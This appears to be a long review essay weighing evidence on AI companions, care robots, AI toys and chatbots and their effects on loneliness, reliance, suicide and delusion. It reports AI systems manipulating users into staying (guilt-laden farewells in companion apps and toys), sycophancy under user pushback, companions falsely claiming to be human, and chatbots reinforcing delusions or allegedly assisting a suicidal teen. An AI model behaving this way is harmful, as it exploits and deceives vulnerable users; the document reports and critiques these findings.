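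The term "deception" covers several different mistakes. Palmier, Rigaud and colleagues (2024), in *Identification of Ethical Issues and Practice Recommendations*, summarise three kinds that Portacolone and colleagues identified for people with cognitive impairment:

- A person may be wrong about who or what controls the device, for example by thinking that a doctor reads the messages they send to a medical chatbot.
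- A person may believe that the robot's displays of emotion are real. Some older people fear that their robot will forget them while they are away from home.
- A person may be wrong about what the robot is, and take a robotic animal for a live one.

The survey question is closest to the third kind. The Pepper study concerned the second and may also have involved the first, because an experimenter sat out of sight and prompted the robot to continue. The remedies differ. A company can disclose that a human operator is listening, but this will do little for a resident who forgets being told.

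### Robots for autistic children

Researchers have proposed humanoid robots for autistic children because a robot's social behaviour is simple, predictable and easy to repeat. A child can practise taking turns with a partner that never gets impatient. Kim and Jeon pooled five randomised trials of these robots, with 151 children. Social and communication skills improved by an average of 0.45 standard deviations, but the uncertainty range was −0.52 to 1.42, so the true average effect could be anything from moderate harm to a large benefit.

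The trials also measured different things, including eye contact, gestures and whether a child followed someone else's gaze. More eye contact during robot sessions is useful mainly if it carries over to the child's interactions with parents and classmates.

Kim and Jeon did not include attachment among the seven kinds of outcome they pooled. Their results therefore cannot show whether the experimenters were right to warn of an autistic boy's "permanent attachment" to the robot NAO.

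Trials with other children give mixed results. In one that Kim and Jeon describe, levels of the stress hormone cortisol fell much further in children who had a NAO robot with them. In another, healthy children went through something stressful, and those with a robot lost more of their good mood than those without one. A robot may be able to distract a child from a needle but not comfort a child well after an upsetting experience.

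### What talking toys said and recorded

Toys that contain language models reach children without a therapist or researcher present. In 2025 the American consumer group PIRG tested four of them. According to NYPIRG's *Trouble in Toyland* (2025), some of the toys talked in depth about sexual topics, gave advice on where a child could find matches or knives, and acted dismayed when testers said they had to leave.

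The worst of the four toys PIRG tested was Kumma, a plush bear made by FoloToy. The National (2025) reports that the bear gave detailed instructions for lighting a match and sometimes discussed sexual topics for more than ten minutes. FoloToy changed the bear after an internal safety audit. According to a passage from PIRG's report reposted by FlowingData (2025), one toy brought up sexual ideas the testers had not mentioned, and two of the four "at times discouraged us from leaving".

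This is the same tactic as the companion chatbot's "Don't leave me". A five-year-old, who may already find it hard to stop playing, may take the plea literally and think that the bear will be sad, whereas an adult can recognise it as a way to keep people online.

*AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (Daily Voice, 2026) reports that two of the seven toys PIRG tested in 2026, the GoLabs AI Panda and the Alilo Smart AI Bunny, gave sexually explicit answers. The panda also listed ten places to look for knives around the house. Both toys' safety filters became less reliable as conversations went on, so a parent who tries out a toy only briefly could easily miss the problem.

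Screening out forbidden topics is only part of making a toy safe. In PIRG's 2025 tests, a wheeled robot called Miko 3 had stronger guardrails than Kumma, according to The New York Times' *FoloToy AI toy bear ‘Kumma’ speaks of sex, knives and pills*. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), based on Miko 3 and two other toys, rated the overall risk of AI toys "Unacceptable". It considered attachment, privacy and child development as well as content. Education Week's *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (2026) reports that 27% of responses were unsuitable for children, but does not make clear whether this figure refers to one toy or all three.

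NYPIRG warns that the toys can also record a child's voice and gather other sensitive data, and Common Sense Media found that some listen constantly. Amir (2026), in *Experts warns AI toy apps for kids are tracking users*, reports similar concerns about the apps for such toys. Curio, which makes one of the toys Common Sense Media tested, told Education Week that its products put "parent permission and control at the center". Parental control is valuable, but it does not settle whether a company should have access to what a child tells a toy in confidence.

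Jim Steyer, the head of Common Sense Media, complains that nobody has tested these toys on children in a realistic way. The watchdogs' own tests did not involve children either; researchers talked to the toys themselves. These tests show that the toys can produce dangerous or clingy replies, which is reason enough to fix them, but they do not show how often children hear such replies or how children react. Without waiting for that evidence, Amazon was pulling many AI toys from its store and introducing stricter checks in December 2026, according to *Amazon is pulling many AI toys from its store* (Ulanoff, 2026).

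### Adding to human care or replacing it

The economic pressure to replace carers, which Sparrow and Sparrow warned about, is real. Berridge and colleagues cite a report that ageing departments in 21 American states had given out more than 20,000 robot pets to lonely older people. Japan's government promotes care robots partly because care workers are scarce. Palmier and colleagues found that older people and carers fear that machines will replace humans.

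Researchers, including Kim and Jeon, mostly agree that robots should only supplement human care. Moyle and colleagues write that Paro should not replace staff time and is best used when staff are busy elsewhere. But most of the trials behind these recommendations could not test substitution because they added a robot to existing care. Paro's modest benefits in Australia are therefore not evidence of how residents would fare in a home that bought the robot and cut staff hours.

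A better test compares the robot with a person. In *PARO ROBOT INTERACTION DECREASES PAIN AND AGITATION SCORES IN HOSPITALIZED OLDER ADULTS*, Cacchione, Munsterman and colleagues (2023) gave 45 hospital patients with dementia or delirium two one-hour sessions with Paro, while 42 others spent the time with a research assistant. This comparison is still limited, because a research assistant is a stranger and lacks what a regular carer may know about a patient, such as a dislike of closed curtains.

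Critics worry that AI toys will displace parents, friends and imagination in children's lives. In *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025), an NPR story carried by OPB, Rachel Franz of the advocacy group Fairplay says that AI toys can displace "human-to-human interactions" and play that uses all the senses. Brookings' *Why AI toys shouldn't make the list this holiday season* (2026) describes a good toy as "90% kid and 10% toy". A talking bear supplies the half of the conversation that a child would have to invent for a silent one. Displacement is plausible, but the toy tests did not measure how children spent their time.

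*A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement* (Inoue, Kono and colleagues, 2026) is the trial that came closest to using a robot in place of staff attention. In six Japanese group homes, staff put Paro on a table in the common room, announced "Paro is here" and then mostly stayed out of the way for an hour, once a week in some homes and three times a week in others. After a month, staff in the three-times group reported a larger fall in the burden of care, by about 3 points on a 60-point scale. The difference in residents' symptoms was not statistically significant.

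This evidence is weak. The staff who gave the ratings knew how often residents saw the robot, the two groups had different scores at the start, and no group went without Paro. The pandemic ended the trial early, with 85 people, and one of the researchers works at the institute that developed Paro. If the result is right, the benefit to staff was clearer than the benefit to residents. A home could use that relief to give residents more conversation or to employ fewer people, but the trial did not measure staff hours.

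## Surveys and records of everyday chatbot use

A researcher in a care home can observe perhaps a few dozen people with a robot, while a chatbot company has a record of everything its users type. OpenAI and Anthropic have both run software over millions of conversations to count the emotional ones. Outsiders cannot check the results against the conversations, and each company decides what to count and publish, but nobody else has data on this scale.

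Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) reports that people sought coaching, counselling, companionship, romantic roleplay or relationship advice in 2.9% of conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5% of conversations. Anthropic started with about 4.5 million conversations, excluded those in which people were producing stories or other content, and used software to find the relevant ones. These figures are a poor guide to apps such as Replika or Character.AI, because Claude is a general chatbot for adults and Anthropic trains it to discourage sexual roleplay.

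Later figures are higher, but they cover more kinds of conversation. In Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), about 6% of conversations from March and April 2026 asked for advice on what to do in the user's own life. More than half of these concerned health or careers, and only 12% concerned relationships. According to *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals* (Faisal, 2026), a document that an OpenAI employee gave The New York Times puts the share of ChatGPT conversations seeking life advice at about 15%, nearly half of them about relationships and other interpersonal problems.

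The figures of 2.9%, 6% and 15% don't establish a rising trend, because the later two include people asking whether to pay off a credit card and the earliest probably doesn't. Personal use in general seems to have grown. Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*, reports OpenAI data in which work fell from 51.6% to 32.2% of consumer requests. But personal use also includes tasks such as planning a holiday, so its growth doesn't confirm a rise in the uses those three figures measure.

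Anthropic also used another copy of Claude to judge the quality of Claude's guidance, and found sycophancy in 9% of the conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships. Claude was twice as likely to be sycophantic when users argued with it (18% against 9%), and they argued more often about relationships than about other subjects. Tests with simulated users had suggested that models give way under pressure, and these records show it happening with real people.

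### Shares of conversations and shares of people

The share of conversations of a given kind does not show how many people have them. Suppose 100 people each have 100 conversations, and 3% of all the conversations are emotional. Everyone might have had three emotional conversations, or three people might have had only emotional conversations, which would be much more worrying.

In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) found a pattern closer to the second. The team, from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, wrote 25 classifiers, each a question for a language model to answer about a conversation, such as whether the chatbot called the user "honey" or "sweetie". They ran these on more than 3 million conversations from late 2024, which no person read. They focused on "power users", who had ranked among the 1,000 heaviest users of ChatGPT's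 advanced voice mode on at least one day.

Phang and colleagues used classifiers to detect signs of emotional use in the conversations of about 6,000 power users who spoke mainly English. Most users set off a typical classifier in fewer than 1% of their conversations, or never. Only the top tenth showed regular emotional use, and a few people set off some classifiers in more than half of their conversations. Over time, the signs of emotional use mostly stayed level or declined, but they increased in a small group. The researchers could not tell whether the chatbot or something else in those people's lives caused the increase.

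They also surveyed 4,076 users, and only a minority of either power users or ordinary voice users considered ChatGPT a friend. Those who did were more likely to express affection to it and seek its support, which is some evidence that the classifiers are valid.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week, 0.15% of users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. These groups overlap somewhat. Based on ChatGPT's more than 800 million weekly users at the time, Platformer converted these percentages into 1.2 million, 1.2 million and 560,000 people, respectively.

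These totals are uncertain. If OpenAI's software wrongly flagged only one user in 1,000, it would flag 800,000 people by mistake. OpenAI acknowledges that it accepts some false alarms to catch more real cases, and that small changes in method can affect the estimates considerably. The software will also miss people who hide their distress. Different people have crises in different weeks, so the number affected over a year is probably much larger than the weekly figure. The totals don't show that ChatGPT made anyone suicidal, since any group of 800 million people includes many suicidal people.

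### Surveys of adults and children

Surveys count people directly, but their results depend heavily on the question asked. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites American surveys in which 10% of adults use chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. Shi and colleagues cite another survey in which about 25% of AI users have turned to it for emotional support. The 10% and 25% figures are compatible, since the second covers only AI users and probably includes many who sought support only once.

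The figures for American teenagers vary even more. In the surveys that Nguyen and colleagues cite, 12% use chatbots for emotional support or advice and 16% for casual conversation. But Zhang and colleagues cite a national survey in which about three-quarters had used an AI companion, and more than half did so at least a few times a month. Teenagers who use a companion only for entertainment would presumably be counted too, so the three-quarters figure is better evidence of how many teenagers companies can reach than of how many depend on a chatbot.

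The China Youth and Children Research Center surveyed more than 8,500 Chinese minors in 2025. Over 60% had used AI, and more than 20% agreed that they wanted to chat only with AI, not with other people, according to *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua. Xinhua did not specify whether the 20% referred to all the children or only to those who used AI. A 13-year-old might agree with the statement after an argument with her parents and be out with friends the next day, so the figure may be less alarming than it would be if taken literally.

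Sahandi and Banks (2026), in *Self-Expansion Through AI*, analysed a survey of 467 British and American adults who talk to AI for social purposes. Three-quarters named a general chatbot such as ChatGPT or Gemini as their companion, rather than a companion app. The respondents were 38 years old on average and spent about five and a half hours a week with their companion.

Sahandi and Banks sorted survey respondents into five groups, from people who treated the AI as a useful object to people who felt closely bonded to it. Practical and emotional use tended to go together. Some people felt deep companionship without believing that the AI had a mind, which counts against Sparrow's claim that such comfort depends on a delusion. People with closer bonds felt much more cared for, but closeness was only weakly related to loneliness. The survey took place at a single point in time, so it cannot show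 whether the bonds affected loneliness.

### What companions do when users say goodbye

Surveys depend on what people notice and remember about their chatbots. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested companion apps directly to find out how they treat their users. They first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. In three sets of conversations, 11% to 23% contained a farewell, and the share passed 50% in some of the longest ones. A farewell signals that the user is about to leave, and most of these apps earn more when people stay.

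The researchers then tested six popular companion apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four pairs of messages with a companion before sending a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". The team collected 200 replies from each app, and two of the researchers judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative.

| App | Manipulative replies out of 200 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 118 | 59% |
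| Talkie | 114 | 57% |
| Replika | 62 | 31% |
| Character.ai | 53 | 26.5% |
| Chai | 27 | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0 | 0% |

The paper's headline figure of 37% excludes Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation. With Flourish included, the share is 31% of all 1,200 replies. Flourish's result shows that a companion app can let users leave without using these tactics, so the technology does not make the tactics inevitable.

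A language model wrote the user's side of every conversation, although the abstract refers to "real farewells". On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers also picked popular characters from the screen. Some of these may be jealous or possessive by design, and users who choose such characters may enjoy hearing them protest. The figures therefore fairly describe what the apps produce, but not how often a typical user hears such lines from a companion they know well.

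De Freitas and colleagues do not know whether the lines came from instructions, training for engagement or the models' general tendencies. This makes it hard to accuse the companies of manipulation under definitions that require intent. Klenk's definition applies more easily because it requires only carelessness about whether an influence is good for people.

### Whether the tactics keep people talking

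To measure the effect of these lines, the researchers had 1,161 American adults talk for 15 minutes to Jessie, a companion built on GPT-4. Each person then had to send a farewell and received either a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative replies copied from the apps. After that they could leave or keep talking for up to ten minutes. The table shows how common each tactic was in the apps and how people responded to it in the experiment.

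| Tactic | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Average time before leaving | Messages sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggesting that the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Implying that the companion will suffer | 21% | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
| Pressing for an answer | 20% | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Hinting at something the user will miss | 16% | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Describing physical restraint | 13% | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
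| Ignoring the farewell | 3% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Neutral goodbye | Not applicable | 16 seconds | 0.2 |

The shares add up to more than 100%, presumably because some replies used more than one tactic. People stayed longer after each of the five tactics than after the neutral goodbye. The most effective tactic was the hint, "before you go, I want to say one more thing". De Freitas and colleagues report that it led to up to 14 times more engagement, measured by the number of messages. People stayed about 80 seconds longer.

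The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of manipulation. "Goodbye and take care" needs no answer, whereas most people would reply to almost any question or unfinished remark. A neutral question such as "What are you doing later?" would have been a better control. Participants were also told when to say goodbye, so they had not decided to leave.

The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued. In three-quarters of them, people repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% they were polite about it, with some reassuring Jessie. Others were less gentle, including one who wrote, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol". Statistical analysis linked the extra messages to curiosity and anger, but not to enjoyment or guilt. However, people rated these feelings only after the conversation, so their ratings may partly reflect what they had just done.

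The plea that resembles Mia's "Don't leave me" was the least effective of the five. This is weak evidence about how attached users would respond, because people probably feel little guilt about leaving a chatbot they started using 15 minutes ago. In a second experiment, with 1,160 people, the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15. This shows that such messages can work without a relationship, but ten extra minutes are too few to test whether a relationship would strengthen the effect.

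In a final experiment, 1,137 people read one of the replies and imagined receiving it from an app. On a 100-point scale, their intention to stop using the app averaged 43 after the hint, 46 after a neutral reply, 70 after the plea and 74 after the line about physical restraint. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to avoid crude begging but not to drop the hint, which is the most effective tactic. According to a later summary from the HBS AI Institute (2026), the hint arouses less curiosity in people who see it as manipulative, so teaching users to recognise it may give them some protection.

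### Companions that claim to be human

In November 2026 Andelka Phillips, a legal scholar at the University of Leicester, asked seven chatbots whether they were human. She reports in *The Ticker Tape* that five said they were. Two were characters on Character.ai, one of them Oscar Wilde, and a third was a time traveller on the app Kindroid who claimed to be human, "mostly". A companion on Nastia said it was "fully flesh and blood", but another on the same app admitted that it was not quite human. One on Nomi said "I definitely think I'm human", then said when pressed that it could not tell whether it was an AI. Only Pi, a general conversational assistant, plainly called itself an AI.

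A test of seven chatbots with a few questions is too small to show how common such answers are. The Oscar Wilde reply is fairly harmless, since users presumably know they are not talking to the real Wilde, who died in 1900. The Nastia and Nomi replies are harder to defend, because someone who sincerely asks whether they are talking to a person may be confused or frightened and needs a true answer. An app could answer this question truthfully and otherwise keep its characters in role.

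### Following the same people for a year

Surveying the same people repeatedly can at least establish whether loneliness or chatbot use came first. In Folk and Dunn's 12-month survey, for example, each seemed to lead to the other. Researchers usually compare people who were equally lonely at the start and check whether those who used chatbots more had become lonelier by the next survey. They then compare people who used chatbots equally at the start and check whether the lonelier ones had increased their use. This accounts for where people began, but it assumes that no other change in their lives affected both loneliness and chatbot use.

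Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again after an average of 12 months. About a quarter of those 439 had stopped using the app. Among the 331 who were still using chatbots, 217 included companionship in their description of the relationship, up from 173 in the first survey.

People for whom the chatbot was a bigger part of daily life at the start used it more for companionship a year later (a standardised coefficient of 0.32) and confided in it more (0.28). The first coefficient means that people one standard deviation higher on the starting measure averaged 0.32 standard deviations higher on companionship use. These moderate links fit the theory that routine use can turn into emotional use.

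The links with wellbeing are much weaker. Heavier use at the start had no significant direct link with wellbeing a year later. Zhang and colleagues instead propose a chain in which heavy users keep using the chatbot heavily, spend less time with people in person and so feel worse. Heavier use at the second survey was associated with less time with people in person (−0.17), and more time in person was associated with higher wellbeing (about 0.14). Multiplying the two suggests that someone one standard deviation above average in chatbot use would be only 0.02 standard deviations lower in wellbeing through this chain.

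Zhang and colleagues assumed the direction of the chain and did not test it. They measured current chatbot use, time with people and wellbeing in the same survey, so the results would fit equally well if unhappy people went out less and used chatbots more. They also state in the abstract that lower in-person contact mainly explained the link between chatbot use and wellbeing. The results do not support this, because the estimate for the part of the link that contact does not explain (−0.06, not statistically significant) is larger than the estimate for the part it does. Almost two-thirds of the original participants did not return, and they may have differed from those who did.

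A smaller study, *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026), followed up 114 adults who had taken part in a five-week experiment in 2024. When the experiment ended, they rated their reasons for using AI: to escape problems, have company, be entertained or get things done. A year later, they answered questions about problematic use, meaning use that is hard to control and interferes with the rest of life.

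Stronger motivation of any of the four kinds predicted more problematic use. What people used AI for explained more of this link than how often they used it. Even people who had wanted a practical tool were at greater risk mainly if they had come to use it to manage their feelings. Loneliness, impulsiveness and mental health at the start did not reliably predict problematic use, and age was the only personal characteristic that did. If this is right, a company that monitors only for long hours of use will overlook many of those at risk.

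However, this result is less secure than it seems. Suh and colleagues measured problematic use only at the end, so some participants may have had the problem from the beginning. The questionnaire they adapted counts turning to a chatbot to relieve anxiety or helplessness as a symptom, so people who use AI to manage their feelings will score higher on that question almost by definition. The researchers also left out the questions about distress when the chatbot is unavailable and failed attempts to cut down, which are the closest to what most people mean by addiction. The study had 114 participants, so it could have missed a modest effect of loneliness.

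### How support turns into reliance

Interviews can reveal steps in a user's relationship with a chatbot that statistical coefficients leave out. *The User-In-Context Framework* summarises several studies of Replika users. Many described the relationship much as they would a human friendship, and in a study that followed users over time, they came to trust the chatbot more and tell it more. Attachment tended to form when people were distressed and isolated and found the chatbot comforting. But the relationships varied a lot, and some users regarded theirs as a game or a way to reflect on themselves.

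Shi and colleagues back their theory of accidental emotional support with an analysis of a Reddit community for people with AI companions, where many of the relationships had begun with ordinary tasks. Anthropic also noticed that long counselling or coaching conversations with Claude sometimes turned into companionship.

Nguyen and colleagues propose that reliance on a chatbot becomes overreliance when it is compulsive, exclusive or reduces a person's autonomy. They reject a limit based on hours or strength of feeling, since love for a chatbot may do no harm. For example, a widower who tells a companion chatbot about his sleepless nights, and finds that it helps, is relying on it. If he later cannot go to bed without talking to it, his use has become compulsive. If he stops returning his daughter's calls because he feels the chatbot understands him better, it has become exclusive. If he will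 not decide whether to sell his house until the chatbot approves, he has lost some autonomy.

The researchers looked for signs of overreliance in 114 conversation histories donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika, excluding those that were only role-play. They found at least one sign in 63% of the histories, but in only about 10% of users' messages. They found evidence of harm, such as withdrawal from other people, in 12 histories (10.5%). The signs that appeared alongside harm included dependency, distress and a loss of confidence in the user's own judgement, but no single sign reliably indicated harm.

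The gap between 63% and 10.5% is a good reason not to treat every sign of reliance as an emergency. But it may exaggerate how rarely reliance does harm, because a missed phone call or a lost job appears in a transcript only if the user mentions it. The data are also a poor test of how reliance develops, because half of the 63 people whose records had usable dates had histories of about two and a half hours or less. People who agree to share their conversations may also have less to hide than those who refuse.

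### Users who say that chatbots help

Many users report benefits, and some describe a chatbot as the only help they could get. Anthropic found that some people told Claude they had turned to AI because they could not reach or afford a professional. In the survey by Phang and colleagues, both heavy and ordinary users said ChatGPT helped them cope with difficult situations.

Anthropic found that people's language usually became slightly more positive during an emotional conversation with Claude. But people tend to describe a problem before discussing solutions, so their language could become more positive even if they felt no better. Anthropic acknowledges this, and had no information about how anyone felt the next day.

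The most important claim is that chatbots have relieved some users' suicidal thoughts. Nguyen and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Maples and colleagues in which some students who used chatbots based on GPT-3 credited the chatbot with this. Such testimony deserves to be taken seriously, because a person who was about to harm herself and stopped after a conversation knows something that usage records don't contain. If even a few such accounts are accurate, a rule that made companion chatbots unavailable at night could lead to deaths.

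Current users' reports that a chatbot helped them through a suicidal crisis are weak evidence that chatbots prevent suicide overall. These crises often pass within hours or days, so some users would have recovered without a chatbot. A survey of current users leaves out anyone who gave up on the chatbot because it made things worse, and anyone who died. Users who are fond of a companion may also give it too much credit. A more convincing study would recruit people when they first download a companion, ask about suicidal thoughts before they form an opinion of it, and keep following those who delete it.

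## Case reports of deaths, delusions and shutdowns

Most of what the public knows about chatbot users who died comes from lawsuits, in which families have published parts of their relatives' conversations. A few doctors have also published reports on patients who became deluded. A transcript can show whether a chatbot advised a suicidal boy to hide his feelings from his mother, without a control group.

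Transcripts cannot show how common such events are, or what the person would have done without the chatbot. About 9 in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. If ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users in late 2025 had the same suicide rate, about 72,000 of them would die by suicide in a year even if the chatbot had no effect. Court records also omit any suicides that chatbots prevent, because those families have no reason to sue.

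Court papers are also limited as evidence, because a complaint gives only one side's account. When a company asks a judge to dismiss a case early, the judge assumes the alleged facts are true and decides whether they would amount to a violation of the law, so a family can win that ruling without proving anything. A settlement usually ends the case before anyone tests the facts.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

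Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of talking to characters on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October. *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) summarises her central allegation that a manipulative, human-like chatbot drew him into a sexually exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts. In the complaint, she blamed the app's design, including weak protection for children and characters that presented themselves as real people.

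The published messages are less one-sided than the allegation. The New York Times reported that when Sewell mentioned suicide, the character once told him not to talk like that and said it would die if it lost him. This reply discouraged him from suicide, but by using the same kind of guilt as "Don't leave me". The newspaper also reported that a therapist had diagnosed him with anxiety and a mood disorder. Those conditions could have had another cause, or the relationship with the character could have made them worse.

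Character.AI expressed its condolences, contested the claims and argued that the constitutional right to free speech covered its chatbots' words. Google said that it had not designed or managed the app. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to proceed. She was not prepared to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech at that stage, and she let Garcia pursue product liability claims over defects in the app's design.

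No court decided whether the app contributed to Sewell's death. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, and her case ended in October. OpenClassActions' *Character.AI & Google Settle Teen Chatbot Harm Lawsuits* explains that these agreements covered individual families and created no fund for other users.

Character.AI had already stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters in November 2025. It called such measures "extraordinary steps for our company", according to Giella in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. The decision shows that the restriction was feasible, but it was not an admission of fault. American courts generally do not accept later safety improvements as proof of earlier negligence, because that would give companies a reason to leave dangerous products unchanged.

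Kentucky sued the company in January 2026. According to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*, the lawsuit cites the suicides of Sewell and a 13-year-old, and alleges that the company failed to disclose that its chatbots could assure children that the chatbots were real. The Attorney General also blames missing parental controls and poor age checks.

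### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in 2024 and died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that the chatbot, then running on GPT-4o, became his closest confidant, discouraged him from telling his family how he felt and helped him plan his death. They blame its memory, its human-like expressions of empathy and its tendency to agree and to keep conversations going.

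According to the complaint, OpenAI's software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, but nothing ended the conversations or alerted anyone. If true, this is among the most important allegations in the case, because it concerns how the company responded to warnings it already had. The distress detectors discussed earlier raise many false alarms, but hundreds of flags on one account are much harder to dismiss than a single flag. The family also counted 1,275 times that ChatGPT mentioned suicide. This is weaker evidence, since the count would presumably include any messages urging him to call a suicide helpline.

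OpenAI denied responsibility in its November 2025 answer. It said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, that his suicidal thoughts began years before he used ChatGPT, and that he had broken the terms of use, partly by getting around safeguards. The first two points bear directly on causation. The third seems a weak moral defence, because a suicidal 16-year-old is the sort of user who might ignore the terms.

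Both sides' counts could be accurate, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline in one message and give dangerous help in the next. On the day the family sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards worked best in short exchanges and could become less reliable in long ones. OpenAI was describing ChatGPT in general, not Adam's conversations, but its statement is consistent with the tests in which nearly all sycophantic failures came after the first reply.

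In an amended complaint, the family alleged that OpenAI had earlier relaxed its rules so that the model would continue conversations about self-harm instead of refusing. Continuing can be the right response, as it is for a crisis counsellor, but whether it helps depends on what the chatbot says and whether it brings in a human.

Seven more lawsuits followed in November 2025, four over suicides and three over delusions or other psychological harm. On 14 October 2026, eight American states sued OpenAI, following Florida's suit in June. Tech Policy Press reported that the states accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wanted to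 work with states on policy.

The states could win a case about misleading safety claims without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular death. A family seeking damages for a death must normally persuade a court that the chatbot contributed to it, but a state that accuses a company of deceiving consumers may only need to show that the company described its product as safer than it was.

### Delusions and their causes

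The Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested in 2023 that chatbots might fuel delusions in people prone to psychosis. Later clinical reports have made this more plausible. In 2025 Joseph Pierre and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco described a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis or mania who came to believe she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. The chatbot first told her it could not replace her brother, but later encouraged her and told her she was not crazy. She needed hospital treatment, and her delusions went away with antipsychotic medication.

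The patient's doctors had her chat logs, which makes this case better evidence than one based on a relative's recollection. But she also had depression and anxiety, and she was taking a prescribed stimulant and had gone about 36 hours without sleep, both of which can contribute to psychosis. She relapsed three months later, after she had resumed using chatbots. When symptoms disappear after a patient stops a drug and return after the patient restarts it, doctors take this as a sign that the drug may be responsible. That reasoning does not work well for her chatbot use, because before the relapse she had also stopped her antipsychotic and again lost sleep.

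Allan Brooks, a Canadian man with no history of mental illness, spent about 300 hours over three weeks talking to ChatGPT in 2025 and became convinced that he had discovered a revolutionary mathematical theory. He repeatedly asked whether he was deluded, and ChatGPT repeatedly reassured him. According to The New York Times, which analysed the transcript, he began to give up this belief after he described the theory to Google's Gemini, which replied that it was very unlikely to be true. This supports the idea that a chatbot and its user can reinforce each other's beliefs, since a reply from a second chatbot that had not been part of the conversation helped to interrupt the process. Brooks later sued OpenAI.

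Clinicians disagreed about what had happened to Brooks. A psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the conversation for the newspaper saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features. Brooks's own therapist did not think he was psychotic. Neither reading the conversation nor meeting Brooks is obviously the better basis for judging his condition.

There is wider disagreement over whether chatbots produce psychosis in people who would otherwise have stayed well, worsen an existing illness, or merely supply the subject of a delusion, as radio and television did for earlier patients. The third explanation is incomplete when a chatbot agrees with the delusion, because a chatbot, unlike a television, can answer the user's doubts. But someone who is becoming manic may sleep less, talk more and spend all night using a chatbot, so heavy use can be an early symptom as well as a cause.

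Psychiatrists also dispute the popular name, "AI psychosis". James MacCabe of King's College London has argued that it is misleading because the reported cases mainly involve delusions, whereas psychosis often also includes hallucinations and disordered thinking. The name matters for treatment because doctors may look less hard for bipolar disorder if they assume the chatbot is the cause, or may never ask about the chatbot if they assume it is irrelevant.

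Østergaard and colleagues searched the records of nearly 54,000 patients in a Danish psychiatric service and found 38 whose chatbot use had potentially harmful consequences, most often involving delusions. The true number is probably higher because staff had no routine reason to ask about chatbots. The search is more informative than a collection of news stories because it began with a defined group of patients, but it could not establish that chatbots caused any of the 38 to get worse.

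### When a companion changes or disappears

Taking a system away can also do harm. Replika removed erotic role-play in February 2023, shortly after Italy's data protection authority ordered its maker to stop processing Italians' data, partly because of risks to children. Users complained that their companions had become cold, and moderators of a Reddit forum posted suicide prevention resources. The following month, the company restored the feature for users who had joined before the change. De Freitas and colleagues later found that users who thought their companion had become someone else tended to mourn the old one and value the new one less.

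Like chatbots, robots can stop working because they depend on a company's servers. In 2019 Jibo, a household robot that had cost about $900, told its owners that its servers would soon be switched off, thanked them for having it around and danced. The announcement was in one sense honest, but it included another display of affection just as owners were losing the robot.

Moxie was a robot companion for children aged about 5 to 10. In December 2024 its maker, Embodied, announced that it was closing after a funding round failed. Parents posted videos of children crying, and the company provided a letter to help them explain the news. It later released software that let owners with some technical skill run the robot from a computer at home. The robot was meant to encourage children to become attached to it, and the parents who bought it may not have considered that its maker could go bankrupt.

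OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025 when it released GPT-5. After users protested, OpenAI restored the model for paying customers within days. It withdrew GPT-4o again in February 2026, with about two weeks' notice, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Given ChatGPT's popularity, that could be several hundred thousand people. An analysis of 1,482 social media posts about the first withdrawal found that some people depended on the model for work, others saw it as a companion, and many were angry at not being given a choice.

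Such posts show that some people grieved, but not how many or for how long, because people who didn't mind had little reason to post. The case for keeping GPT-4o is also weaker than its users' distress suggests. Adam Raine had been talking to this model, and an update had made it flatter people so much that OpenAI reversed the change, so flattery may have been part of what users missed.

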